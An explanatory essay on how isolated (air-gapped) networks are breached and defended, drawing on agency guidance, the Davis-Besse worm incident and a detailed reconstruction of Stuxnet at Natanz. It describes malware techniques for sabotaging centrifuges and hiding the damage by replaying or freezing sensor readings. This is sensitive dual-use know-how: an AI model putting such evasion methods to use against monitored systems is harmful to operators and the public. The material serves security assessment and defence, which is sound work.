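# Air gaps and one-way links: how isolated networks are breached and how far isolation protects them

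## What an air gap is and what an attacker needs to defeat it

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer or network and all other networks. Armed forces, power companies and banks use air gaps to keep intruders on the internet away from their most sensitive systems. Bruce Schneier's *Air Gaps* (2013) traces the name to the gap of air between such a computer and the internet. The term is older than wireless networking, and two machines with Wi-Fi switched on can connect across a physical gap.

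A widely used definition, in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), has the same weakness because it does not mention radio. It requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that data pass between them only by hand, under human control. In October 2022, members of the forum that sets rules for issuers of web security certificates discussed fixing this omission, and one draft, quoted in *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), added the words "or wirelessly". Other official uses are further from the everyday sense. In *logical perimeter*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, the "air gap" is the place where a responsible person reviews a system's output before anyone outside receives it.

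Shirey's example of an air gap is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another, so the standard definition already includes a way for data to cross the boundary. A crossing is anything that carries information over that boundary: a cable, a drive, a person, a delivery of equipment, or an unintended signal such as the radio energy that leaks from a monitor. An air gap removes network connections but leaves every other crossing in place. Schneier explains that everyone still wants to move files on and off an isolated computer, safely and without a direct connection to the outside world.

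An isolated network is one behind an air gap, or behind links that hardware restricts to one direction. Operators and agencies often use the word more loosely, so an assessor should ask which sense they mean. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, 2026 guidance written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, reserves "physical separation" for networks that share no active equipment with others, and uses "isolation" for the ability to disconnect and keep working. A power company that is "isolated" in this sense may be connected on most days and disconnect in a crisis. The same guidance warns that state-backed intruders enter infrastructure ahead of time to be in place when a conflict starts. Disconnecting then cuts off their commands but leaves any program they have already installed in place.

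### Who isolates systems, and what they are protecting

Governments isolate classified networks. *AIR-FI* (2020), a paper on leaking data by radio, cites the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, which carries top-secret US traffic, as an example. Industrial firms isolate operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical processes such as power plants and factories. Many organisations keep a disconnected copy of their data so that it is out of reach of ransomware, which scrambles files so that attackers can demand payment. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* lists ransomware among the threats that air gaps address. Certificate issuers and software makers also keep signing keys offline. These are the secret numbers used to prove that a certificate or an update is genuine.

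Developers of advanced AI may be the next to adopt air gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an air-gapped network for companies whose models are close to automating AI research. It uses the term "air gap" loosely, since the network may span several sites joined by encrypted links. It lists as an open question whether anyone can secure such long-distance links against a hostile state.

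An intelligence agency mainly needs to stop information from getting out, while a power company mainly needs to stop commands from getting in. A one-way link that sends readings out of a power station stops an outsider from using that link to operate a valve. The same link on an intelligence network would give secrets a path out. Anyone assessing an isolated network therefore has to know what its owner is protecting before judging whether the boundary is adequate.

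Most real systems need some protection against both data leaking out and harmful input getting in. The owner of a signing key has to stop the key from getting out and stop anyone from sending in a false document for signature. Thiergart and colleagues worry about both theft of a model and sabotage of the research behind it, and they base the choice of building standards on which of these the company puts first. Even the power station's outward flow of readings carries a risk, because an intruder on the office network could use them to learn how the plant behaves.

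### Four things an attacker may need

An attack on an isolated network can call for up to four things.

Knowledge of the target covers what equipment and software are inside the network, how they are set up, and what would count as success. Stealing documents requires little of this knowledge because a program can search for files by type or keyword, but breaking a particular machine requires far more.

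To breach an air-gapped network, an attacker must get code or a doctored device across the boundary and then get the code to run. The security company ESET (2021) compared 17 families of malware built to attack air-gapped networks and found that all of them arrived on USB drives. Some exploited a software flaw and ran without anyone's help, some relied on tricking a user into opening a file, and some needed a person on the spot to start them deliberately.

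The attacker also needs code that can run unattended. An intruder on an ordinary network can type a command, look at the result and decide what to type next. Behind an air gap, the malware may have to find its target, time its actions and avoid detection without further instructions. In about half of the malware families that ESET studied, the attacker had no way to send commands, so the malware carried out a fixed list of tasks, usually surveying the system and copying files. Most of the other families supported only a few simple commands.

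Last, the attacker needs a way to get information out of the isolated network. This may be the data a spy wants to steal, or feedback about what the attack found or did, which lets the attacker correct mistakes.

Not every attack needs all four. For example, an insider at the keyboard can take the place of code that runs unattended. What an attack needs depends most on whether its aim is sabotage or espionage, as two hypothetical cases show.

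A town runs its water pumps from an isolated network. Attackers learn from a public tender which programmable logic controllers the waterworks bought; these are small industrial computers that drive motors, valves and other machinery. They infect the laptop of a maintenance contractor, who plugs it into the network in March. Their program reaches the controllers, confirms that the pumps are the expected model, and in August drives them until they fail. No information leaves the waterworks, and the attackers learn of the damage from the newspaper.

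The same attackers want a draft treaty from the isolated network of a foreign ministry. Their program gets in on a disc of reference documents and finds the draft within the hour. But the ministry destroys every disc that comes in, lets no storage out, and keeps phones and other receivers well away from its machines. The attack matched the one on the waterworks up to the last step, but a year later the program still hasn't been able to get the draft out to the attackers.

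Saboteurs who can't get data out of the network can't see what their program is doing there. Had the waterworks replaced its pumps in April, the program would have found no match, and nobody could have known that it needed correcting or sent a new version. Such attackers have to plan for everything in advance. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* of 2011, the makers of Stuxnet, malware aimed at industrial equipment in Iran, built every function needed for the sabotage into the program because the key computer probably had no outbound connection.

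ESET's survey found that all 17 malware families it covered were designed for espionage, but it counted only malware with some way to pass information from the isolated system back to the attacker. It would have excluded a purely destructive program that had no such means. The survey is therefore good evidence about how spies work, but poor evidence about how rarely attackers carry out sabotage without getting information back.

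A spy needs a channel out of the network, and what the spy can steal depends on how fast the channel is. At one bit per second, which is very slow, a 256-bit signing key gets out in under five minutes, while a one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a large AI model, would take about 250,000 years. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a physical limit on the rate at which data can leave the innermost part of the network, so that the model cannot leave that way even if every other defence fails. Such a limit would not protect a signing key, because the key is so small.

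### Side channels and covert channels

Data can leave an air-gapped network without a drive or a cable. Working equipment gives off sound, radio energy, heat and light, together called emanations, which can carry information. TEMPEST, originally a US code name, is now the general term for spying through emanations and for protecting against it.

A side channel is an emanation that reveals data without any malware in the equipment. For example, the radio energy from a monitor cable varies with the picture on the screen, and a suitable receiver nearby can recover some of that picture. A covert channel is a signal that malware deliberately sends through a medium not meant for communication. For instance, malware can vary a cooling fan's speed to send ones and zeros to a phone in the same room.

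An attacker using a side channel needs some knowledge of the equipment and a receiver near enough to pick up the signal, but does not need to get into the target or run code on it. The attacker can collect only what the equipment happens to give off. A covert channel lets the attacker choose what to send, but only once malware is across the boundary and running, so it solves only the last of the four problems. An attacker with malware on an isolated machine may also have an easier way to get data out. As of December 2021, ESET knew of no publicly confirmed attack that had used a physical covert channel of this kind, and every malware family in its survey carried data out on USB drives.

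### What greater skill could change

Attackers differ in skill and in physical access, and descriptions of them tend to mix the two. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, describe an opponent equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. This opponent also has access that a state has built up over decades. If such an attacker breached an air gap, it would be hard to tell whether expertise or access had made the breach possible.

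A thought experiment can separate the attacker's skill from physical access. The attacker's people can enter only the same buildings as before, handle the same equipment and place a receiver at the same distance. The defender's routines also stay the same, with the same drives, deliveries and visitors crossing the boundary. But the attacker's skill grows without limit, so that the attacker finds every software flaw and draws every conclusion the available facts allow. Which of the four needs become easier to meet?

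Skill seems to help an attacker most with writing code that runs unattended, because that requires foresight. It should also improve the attacker's knowledge of the target, up to a point. A brilliant analyst can infer a great deal from tenders, manuals and job advertisements, but cannot deduce a setting that an engineer changed last week without telling anyone. Skill can turn a file that arrives on the network into a running program, but it has no obvious effect on whether any file arrives. Nor can it raise the limit on how much data gets out. Schneier recommends moving files on the smallest possible storage device, because malware cannot take away more than the device holds. A more skilful attacker can still choose better what to put on it.

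Skill and physical access are harder to separate when people are involved. An attacker skilled at deception might persuade an employee by email to carry in a drive, and so gain something close to physical access. It is simplest to count deception from a distance as skill, and an agent or willing accomplice on site as access. ESET's survey divides malware families in a similar way. In most of them, the attackers worked entirely remotely. They infected a connected computer, and the malware stayed there until someone plugged in a USB drive that would later go into an isolated machine. In the other families, all the evidence pointed to an operator or collaborator on site.

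Some practitioners start from the view that isolation limits what even a skilled attacker can do. The Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, found nothing to suggest that an attack through the internet could make a nuclear reactor malfunction and breach its containment. It described layers of defence meant to ensure that only someone with unescorted access to the plant could begin a cyber incident affecting its critical systems. But the finding covers only internet attacks and one extreme outcome, and its account of the defences describes what their designers intended, which is weaker evidence than a test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not treat isolation as enough. It notes in its 2024 *Backgrounder on Cyber Security* that plants isolate their safety and security systems from external networks, and that every reactor operator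 must still have a cyber security plan.

The opposite view is that no working system is truly isolated. Eric Byres, a specialist in industrial control security, argued in 2011 that protection by air gaps was the leading myth of the field. Control systems need corrected programs, software updates and new production recipes, and without a network connection, engineers will bring these in on laptops and USB drives, which are harder to keep track of. A skilled attacker then only needs to compromise something that engineers will bring in anyway. Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), a reply to Byres, granted that operators now kept old-style air gaps mainly for the most sensitive control systems, but argued that one-way hardware preserves their most important benefits while letting the business see live data. Its author had just joined a company that sells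 such hardware, which is a reason for some caution. However, the GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, which does not sell the hardware, makes the related point that one-way links make it much harder to attack a system and extract information along the same path.

Both camps can be right about the facts, since a reactor may be unreachable from the internet and still receive a technician's laptop every month. They disagree about whether an operator can make the remaining crossings so few and so restricted that even an attacker with unlimited skill has almost nothing to exploit, and can keep them that way for years while the plant still needs repairs.

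## Finding the connections that an isolated network still has

An operator can restrict only the connections it knows about. Someone may have bridged the gap years ago with a cable, a modem or a firewall rule and never updated the network diagrams. An assessor's first job is therefore to test whether the air gap exists.

### How often the gap is missing

In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, told Congress that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, the department had never found the network that ran the plant to be separate from the office network. The two had 11 direct connections on average and up to 250 in extreme cases, according to the transcript, *Cybersecurity* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2011). The companies had volunteered for the assessments, and McGurk did not say how many had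 believed they were isolated. His testimony is strong evidence that ordinary industrial firms of the time had connected plants, but we can learn little from it about classified government networks.

Recent figures are less stark, though they measure something looser. In its 2025 field work, the industrial security company Dragos found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of its assessments (Dragos, *Launched*, 2026). Dragos sells protection for such networks, and "poor" is its own judgement. Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a training company. Of the 22% whose organisations had suffered an incident in the past year, half reported unauthorised access from outside. That share is rough because it represents only about 36 organisations. The SANS Institute attributes much of this exposure to remote access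 that companies added hurriedly in 2020 and never properly reorganised.

The US civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, searched an unnamed infrastructure operator's network for intruders, with help from the Coast Guard (CISA, 2025). Using an account with no special privileges on an ordinary office workstation, the team opened a connection to a machine on the network segment that held the plant's supervisory control system. The firewalls or access rules that should have blocked the connection were misconfigured. The test showed that the path was open, but not that an intruder could have operated the plant. The team found no intruder, but it could not check for every technique it had planned to because the operator had kept too few logs.

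Other connections bypass the office network. A water utility may fit a cellular modem at a remote pumping station so that an engineer can check the station from home. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) describes a July 2026 US government warning about attacks on water-sector controllers reachable from the internet. Some attackers changed passwords to lock operators out, and the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The warning said that routine scans often miss cellular modems. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* examined 4,131 internet addresses whose responses identified them as equipment from Rockwell, a large maker of controllers. About 1,500 were cellular modems connected to a controller.

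Nobody can use such counts to calculate what share of supposedly air-gapped networks are actually connected. Flare's *427 or 4 Devices?* put the number of reachable industrial systems in the United Kingdom at 564, and showed that two reasonable ways of querying the same kind of device gave counts that differed by a factor of about 100. An assessor can use a scan to prove that a particular connection exists, but not that a site is isolated.

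### The contractor's line at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer reached the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Slammer exploited a flaw in a Microsoft database program and spread by sending copies of itself to random internet addresses. The NRC (2003), the US nuclear regulator, traced its route. The plant owner's corporate firewall blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used, but a consultant who supplied software to the owner had a leased data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's company, entered the corporate network through that line, and then spread to the plant network, which had no firewall of its own.

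The worm's traffic clogged the network and stopped computers from communicating. Operators lost a display of critical safety readings for 4 hours 50 minutes and the plant process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes. The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. Poulsen (2003), in *US warns nuke plants of worm threat*, reported that an analogue backup of the safety display also kept working, and that the NRC required safety systems to be either isolated or able only to send data out.

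The reactor happened to be shut down and empty of fuel at the time. In a letter to the regulator, a member of Congress asked what losing both monitoring systems would have meant at a running plant, and pointed out that future worms would not strike only empty ones (Markey, 2003). The objection is fair, since the outcome was mild partly because of luck. Still, the innermost systems stayed isolated even though the boundary around the monitoring network had failed.

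The regulator had warned plants about this kind of bypass in a security order eleven months earlier. The owner's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers, who according to Poulsen were responsible for the line. The engineers also did not know that Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw six months before. Afterwards the plant put a firewall between the plant and corporate networks and required staff to document every external connection.

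Slammer spread to random targets and had no code specific to nuclear plants, so once the line was there, the attack required neither skill nor physical access. A skilled attacker can do better than chance by studying a plant's contractors and looking for such lines, so an incomplete map poses a greater risk when the attacker is more capable.

### Drawing the map and checking it

The *CI Fortify* guidance of July 2026, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, sets out six steps for an operator that wants to be able to disconnect its vital systems in a crisis. The same steps can be used to audit a network that is supposed to be isolated already.

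The operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service. It then works out which customers depend on that service, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a target for what they need, in megawatts or gallons of water a day. The operator needs this target to judge whether a disconnected plant is working well enough. Next, the operator groups machines that are equally critical and face similar threats, so that each group can have its own boundary.

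The fourth step is to map every link from the vital systems to office networks, the internet, cloud services, other utilities, and suppliers who log in from outside, including those who do so only in emergencies. The operator also notes where its traffic passes over somebody else's equipment, such as a telephone company's network, a satellite or a radio link. Each entry should give the link's owner, the kind of information it carries, and how long the plant can manage without it. Listing the consultant's line at Davis-Besse would have meant finding an owner for it, which would have brought the engineers into the discussion.

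In January 2026 the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, and partners from six other countries published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which covers the connections that an operator decides to keep. It recommends a written business case for each one, stating its purpose, the harm a compromise could do, the senior person who accepts the risk, and whether the link will make the plant harder to isolate later. Suppliers should connect to an intermediate system outside the plant network, and only when they have work to do. Equipment inside the plant should open all connections outwards, so that no machine at the boundary accepts connections started from outside. This reduces exposure but does not make a link one-way, because an ordinary connection carries replies back in.

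The assessor has to check the map against the actual network. The NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link may be missing from the network diagrams and still form part of the network's edge. CISA's test, which is easy to repeat, is to try to reach the plant from an ordinary office computer. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular attempts in both directions, along with checks of routing tables, the lists that network devices use to decide where to send traffic. None of these checks will reliably find a modem that connects a pump directly to a mobile network. To find one, someone has to walk round the site, open the cabinets and compare the equipment with the drawings and the telephone bills.

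### Separation, isolation and the five-stage plan

In the fifth step, the operator builds the points at which it can disconnect. Both physical separation and isolation matter, and a network can have either without the other. Isolation, in the guidance, means being able to disconnect and keep working. A physically separate network shares no switches, routers or computers with any other. The separation should extend to backup generators and power supplies, so that nobody can control them from a less critical network. A plant with its own switches and servers is separate, but if its operators log in through an office server, it may fail when someone cuts the link to the office.

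Many companies separate networks through the settings on shared equipment instead of using separate equipment. One switch can behave like several, with office traffic on one virtual network and plant traffic on another. The Australian Signals Directorate considers such controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a temporary measure. An attacker who gains control of the switch can remotely change its settings and rejoin the two networks. If the networks use separate equipment, a remote attacker can't plug in a cable to join them, however skilled. Greater intelligence therefore helps an attacker much more against settings than against separate equipment.

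For the last step, a plan to disconnect, the guidance gives the example of a fictitious electricity transmission company that would cut its links in five stages:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the OT network.
2. Stop staff on the company's own premises from reaching it remotely.
3. Cut all connections between OT and other networks.
4. Cut the less important connections to the OT networks of other companies on the grid.
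5. Isolate the OT network and vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. It can then give up conveniences early, when a threat is only suspected, and delay the disconnections that disrupt its business. But this depends on somebody noticing the threat, and a skilled intruder may already be inside the network, undetected, before any trigger is met.

Whether a company can cut some outside connections and keep others depends on how it built its network. According to the NCSC, a site with one undivided network can do little except drop every outside connection at once. A well-divided site can disconnect a single compromised supplier and keep its other connections. If readings leave the plant through a data diode, which passes data in only one direction, the operator may be able to keep that link running while the others are cut.

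### Dependencies that a disconnection test reveals

Plant systems often rely on services that run elsewhere in the company. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the usual ones, including time signals, login and naming services, shared storage, shared hosts for virtual machines, and backups. These services fail in different ways, and some do not fail during a short test.

The connection to a time source is the easiest to miss. Computers that lose it keep running on their own clocks, which drift apart. Kerberos, a widely used login system, by default rejects requests when two clocks differ by more than five minutes. Clocks that drift apart by one second a day would reach that limit in about ten months. Equipment that compares electrical measurements timed to within millionths of a second can go wrong far sooner. An assessor should measure the drift during the test and calculate when it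 will start to cause problems.

Login and naming services can also appear to work at first, because people who are already logged in stay logged in and machines store one another's addresses for a while. The fault appears when somebody restarts a workstation or an employee tries to log in to one for the first time, so a good test includes both. Security certificates, which machines use to prove their identity, cause trouble only when they expire, so the assessor has to look up the expiry dates.

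When shared storage is lost, programs usually freeze or report missing files within minutes. Losing a controller program kept on an office server is less obvious, because engineers need it only when a controller breaks. Asking them to rebuild a controller during the test will show whether they have another copy.

Virtual machines need a different check, because an office program and a plant program may run on the same physical host, and anyone who controls the host controls both. Blocking network traffic between the two programs doesn't reveal this dependence, since both keep running. Dragos reports that ransomware groups encrypt such hosts, leaving operators unable to see or control equipment that is itself undamaged. The assessor has to find out who can administer the host and from which network, then switch off the office's hosts and see what stops.

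Dependence on a supplier shows up when something breaks and nobody on site can fix it, so the test should include a realistic fault with the supplier's remote access switched off. The NCSC advises checking whether the contract obliges the supplier to come in person. In a crisis, other operators will be asking for the same engineers.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together, because testing one system alone may not reveal its dependence on another. It also tells operators to keep a paper copy of the plan, since the server that holds the electronic copy may be unreachable once the systems are isolated.

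### What isolation costs and where it is not feasible

CISA (2026) called physical isolation "the most risk-effective solution" when it announced the guidance. The agencies give no cost figures, but they expect staff to exchange by hand much of the information that systems now exchange automatically, possibly for a long time. Separate equipment and local copies of shared services also take money and years of work.

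Some operators cannot fully isolate their networks. A service that customers reach over the internet stops working if the link is cut, and safety requirements can make a connection necessary. An operator with hundreds of scattered sites may have to connect them through a telecommunications carrier. The Australian Signals Directorate advises such operators to use dedicated optical fibres where they can, and elsewhere to encrypt the traffic with a separate device and treat the carrier as hostile. Encryption keeps the carrier from reading or altering commands, but the carrier can still cut the line. Operators that must stay connected should also be able to rebuild their vital systems quickly.

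Isolation creates its own security problems. Isolated systems miss software fixes, and outside specialists can no longer monitor them for intrusions. Staff also bring in more files on USB drives, and the machines that check those drives for malware may have stopped receiving updates too.

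## What it took to get Stuxnet into Natanz

Natanz is a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, built largely underground, and its control systems had no connection to the internet. Stuxnet damaged machines there, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. The attack is the most fully documented sabotage of an air-gapped site, but the evidence is uneven. Analysts have reverse-engineered the code and agree on most of what it would do to a machine. Accounts of how it got in come largely from unnamed intelligence sources, and estimates of the damage rest on inspectors' counts of working equipment.

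### The centrifuges and their controllers

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas in a tall, thin cylinder called a rotor, so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each centrifuge separates very little, so a plant pipes many of them together in a cascade. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Gas entered at the tenth stage, and the enriched and depleted gas left at opposite ends.

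In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), control-systems specialist Ralph Langner compared Stuxnet's code with Iranian television footage of the plant. He describes the Iranian centrifuge as an obsolete design whose rotors kept breaking. Iran could make the machines faster than they broke, so it built a protection system that kept a cascade running while individual centrifuges failed. Three fast valves cut a vibrating centrifuge off from the pipes, and an exhaust valve on each stage let out excess gas. One large Siemens programmable logic controller handled these valves for up to six cascades. A smaller Siemens controller on each cascade set the motor speeds through frequency converters, which are programmable power supplies.

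Too much gas pressure can break a rotor, and so can too much speed. The attackers tried pressure first.

### The valve attack of 2007

The oldest known version of Stuxnet targeted the valves. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, reports that someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. The attackers had registered the addresses of its control servers two years earlier. According to Langner, no antivirus company identified the sample as malware for six years.

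Stuxnet first checked whether it had reached the right plant. Engineers give every valve and sensor a label, and the code searched for labels that named one of eight plant modules, one of 18 cascades and a numbered device. It compared those numbers with the layout at Natanz, including the 15 stages, the number of centrifuges in each, and the 163 or 164 centrifuge valves per cascade. It then scored the cascades and selected the six highest-scoring ones. The code repeated the checks whenever engineers loaded a new program into the controller.

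Even with a match, the code waited until the plant was running steadily, which could take about 30 days. At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297, and most of the pressure readings had to be within the expected range. The attack then ran in five steps:

1. The code recorded 21 seconds of normal signals from the valves and sensors.
2. It replayed the recording in a loop, so that the operators' screens and the controller's own program both received normal readings.
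3. It closed the valves on most centrifuges in the six cascades, leaving the stage where gas entered fully open.
4. Gas kept flowing in with no way out, until the pressure near the entry point passed five times its expected value or about two hours had gone by.
5. It opened most of the other valves, blocked all commands for about seven minutes, and reset itself to wait for the next opportunity.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* reports that the attack isolated 110 centrifuges in each cascade. The other 54 formed a narrow cascade with one very wide stage in the middle, where the gas built up.

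The exhaust valves should have released this gas. They had their own small pressure controllers, which the main controller did not operate directly. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that the code changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the small controllers treated any pressure as normal and never opened the valves. The operators' screens, the alarms and the automatic protection all depended on readings that the attackers could alter. A gauge not connected to the controllers would have shown the pressure rising.

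Analysts disagree about how much damage the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues point out that at five times normal pressure the gas could turn solid and seriously damage the whole system. Langner argues that the attackers took care to avoid this, because wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. Repeated stress would instead make rotors fail early, which engineers could blame on the centrifuges' already poor quality. The code monitored pressure and centrifuge status closely throughout, which fits Langner's reading better, though nobody outside the operation knows what limit the attackers had set.

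Outsiders also don't know whether the valve attack worked. It depended on so many details of the plant that a small change there would have disabled it, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade. McDonald and colleagues take the attackers' later switch to a different method as a sign that the first one had not fully met their goals.

### The rotor-speed attack of 2009 and 2010

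In June 2009 the attackers released a version that changed the speed of the rotors, and they released two more in March and April 2010. The code's target checks were simpler. Symantec found that it looked for the smaller type of Siemens controller, a particular network card, and at least 33 frequency converters from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland.

The code then monitored the converters for about 13 days to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, or turns per second. Two hours later it raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, then restored normal operation. About 27 days after that, it took 50 minutes to drop the frequency to 2 hertz, almost a standstill, and bring it back up to 1,064 hertz. It kept alternating the two attacks, about 27 days apart.

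At 1,410 hertz, or 84,600 turns a minute, the rotor wall would move at 443 metres per second. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* puts this at the limit of what the aluminium could withstand. Wall speed is the frequency multiplied by the circumference, so these figures imply a rotor about 10 centimetres across. Stress in a thin spinning cylinder grows with the square of its speed, so raising the frequency from the usual 1,064 hertz to 1,410 would increase the stress by about 76%. The rotors may not have reached full speed in the time allowed, since Langner expects acceleration alone to have taken several minutes. Slowing down was also dangerous, because a rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds and can break each time it passes through one of them.

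The two main analyses disagree about how this version deceived the operators. Symantec reported that it recorded normal frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner says that only the valve attack used replay, and that many publications confuse the two attacks. He says the speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the stored speed readings stopped updating and any screen that displayed them would have shown the last normal value. Either method would have produced a steady, normal number on the screen. Langner adds that anyone in the hall without ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing almost to a stop.

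If engineers suspected the controller and read its program from an infected computer, Stuxnet showed them a clean copy. If they wrote a new program from that computer, Stuxnet infected it before it reached the controller. An investigator therefore needs to read a controller's program from a computer that has never connected to the suspect network.

### What skill supplied and what access supplied

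The Windows part of Stuxnet is the best-known evidence of its makers' skill. The 2010 versions used four zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. They also carried drivers, the low-level programs that run hardware, signed with certificates stolen from two companies so that Windows would accept them as genuine. But the version that carried the valve attack exploited no Windows flaws. It spread through a weakness in Siemens' software, inside the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers.

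Stealing the certificates may have required physical access. Symantec suggested that somebody might have entered the two companies' premises, which were close together, and taken the signing keys, but it had no direct evidence of a break-in. The certificates made the attack easier to hide but were not essential, since the drivers in the June 2009 version were unsigned.

According to Langner, the code for the controllers used features that Siemens had designed into its products and exploited no zero-days in the controllers. A vendor can fix a programming error quickly, but engineers rely on those features, so an attacker can count on them for years. Langner estimates that hiding the attack accounted for well over half of the development cost.

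Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers might have needed six months, not counting testers and managers. A source told De Volkskrant, the Dutch newspaper that investigated the operation, that Stuxnet cost $1–2 billion to develop, and attributed the figure to Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time of the operation. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* reports that two well-known malware researchers doubted that sum. It would be easier to reconcile with Symantec's estimate if it included spies, front companies and test centrifuges, but no public breakdown exists.

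The valve attack required access to details of the plant: the labelling scheme, the number of centrifuges in each stage and the behaviour of the small pressure controllers. Langner joked about how much the supplier of this information seemed to know. He worked out much of the layout from television pictures of Iranian officials posing beside control screens. But the pictures he dates are from 2008 to 2012, and the valve code existed by November 2007, so the attackers must have had other sources.

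The attackers also needed somewhere to test Stuxnet. Langner argues that they must have had a working cascade filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. In January 2011 the New York Times reported that Israel had tried Stuxnet at Dimona, its nuclear complex in the Negev desert, on centrifuges like those at Natanz. In 2012 David Sanger of the same newspaper reported that the United States had run tests at its national laboratories, using centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. Both reports relied on unnamed officials and experts. They fit Langner's technical argument, which does not depend on them.

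Libya had bought its centrifuges from the same Pakistani smuggling network that had supplied Iran, so they gave the attackers access to a copy of Natanz's equipment far from the plant itself. Few attackers could obtain such a copy for a secret plant, however good their programmers.

### An Iranian engineer or a Dutch one

De Volkskrant has published two accounts of how Stuxnet got in, which name different people and different objects. In the first, summarised in NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), American and Israeli agencies asked the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, in 2004 to arrange access to Natanz. The AIVD set up two companies with Iranian employees, references and a record of past work. The Iranians grew suspicious of the first company. The second was an installation firm, and an Iranian engineer whom the AIVD had recruited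 entered the plant several times as its technician.

On those visits he collected information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges, and the Americans and Israelis used it to adapt the code. Around September 2007 he brought Stuxnet in on a USB stick. Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility*, which follows a Yahoo News report, leaves open whether he infected the systems himself or infected the computer of another engineer, who unknowingly passed the malware on.

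In January 2024, after two more years of work, de Volkskrant named a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben, as the person who had brought the malware in. He worked for a transport company in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The AIVD had recruited him in 2005, and in 2007 he reportedly installed water pumps at Natanz that carried an early version of Stuxnet. The newspaper had spoken to 43 people, according to Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024), including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage*. Van Sabben apparently did not know exactly what he was delivering. He died in a motorcycle crash about two weeks after a visit to Iran at the end of 2008.

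Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". An ordinary pump has no computer, and the known 2007 version spread only when someone opened an infected project file in Siemens' engineering software. The story could still be partly right if the pump came with a controller and its project file, or if its installer brought a laptop to set it up, but no source has described such an arrangement. Hayden told the newspaper that the matter was still secret. SecurityWeek considers it unclear whether the attackers used the pump, the USB stick or both.

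The Dutch state has not settled the question in public. The CIVD, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, held an extra meeting with ministers on 18 January 2024 and then saw no reason to ask further questions, according to its annual report, *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten*. This neither confirms nor refutes the newspaper's account. A legal researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* called the AIVD's active participation an assumption that nobody could state with certainty.

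Despite these differences, both accounts describe a person who had an ordinary commercial reason to be inside the plant in 2007, and an intelligence service that spent years preparing the visit. The date fits the sample that reached the scanning service that November, but this is weak support because the sample's date was public before either report appeared. An assessor can conclude from either version that new equipment, the person who installs it and the laptop that configures it all cross the air gap, and that a check for unauthorised USB sticks covers only one way an attacker could use them.

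### How infected contractors replaced the agent

Whoever carried in the first version, the attackers seem to have changed their method by 2009. That version, which attacked valves, could move between computers only inside Siemens project files. Later versions also spread through local networks and, by 2010, from a USB drive as soon as someone viewed its contents on a vulnerable Windows computer. Langner inferred in 2013 that the attackers had lost their direct route to the engineers' machines, or that outside firms they could not reach directly had installed the motor controllers. The 2024 investigation offered an explanation similar to his first, that the CIA and Mossad lost access when van Sabben died. Langner had reached his view from the code years earlier, so these two explanations support each other, although his second remains possible.

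Symantec could work out the new route because each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had infected. Symantec reconstructed about 12,000 infections from 3,280 copies and traced them all to ten initial infections in five organisations with a presence in Iran. NL Times describes the targets as five companies that supplied industrial systems to nuclear facilities. If the clocks were right, the attackers infected the first computer only 12 hours after they finished building the June 2009 version, which suggests they already had a way into that company.

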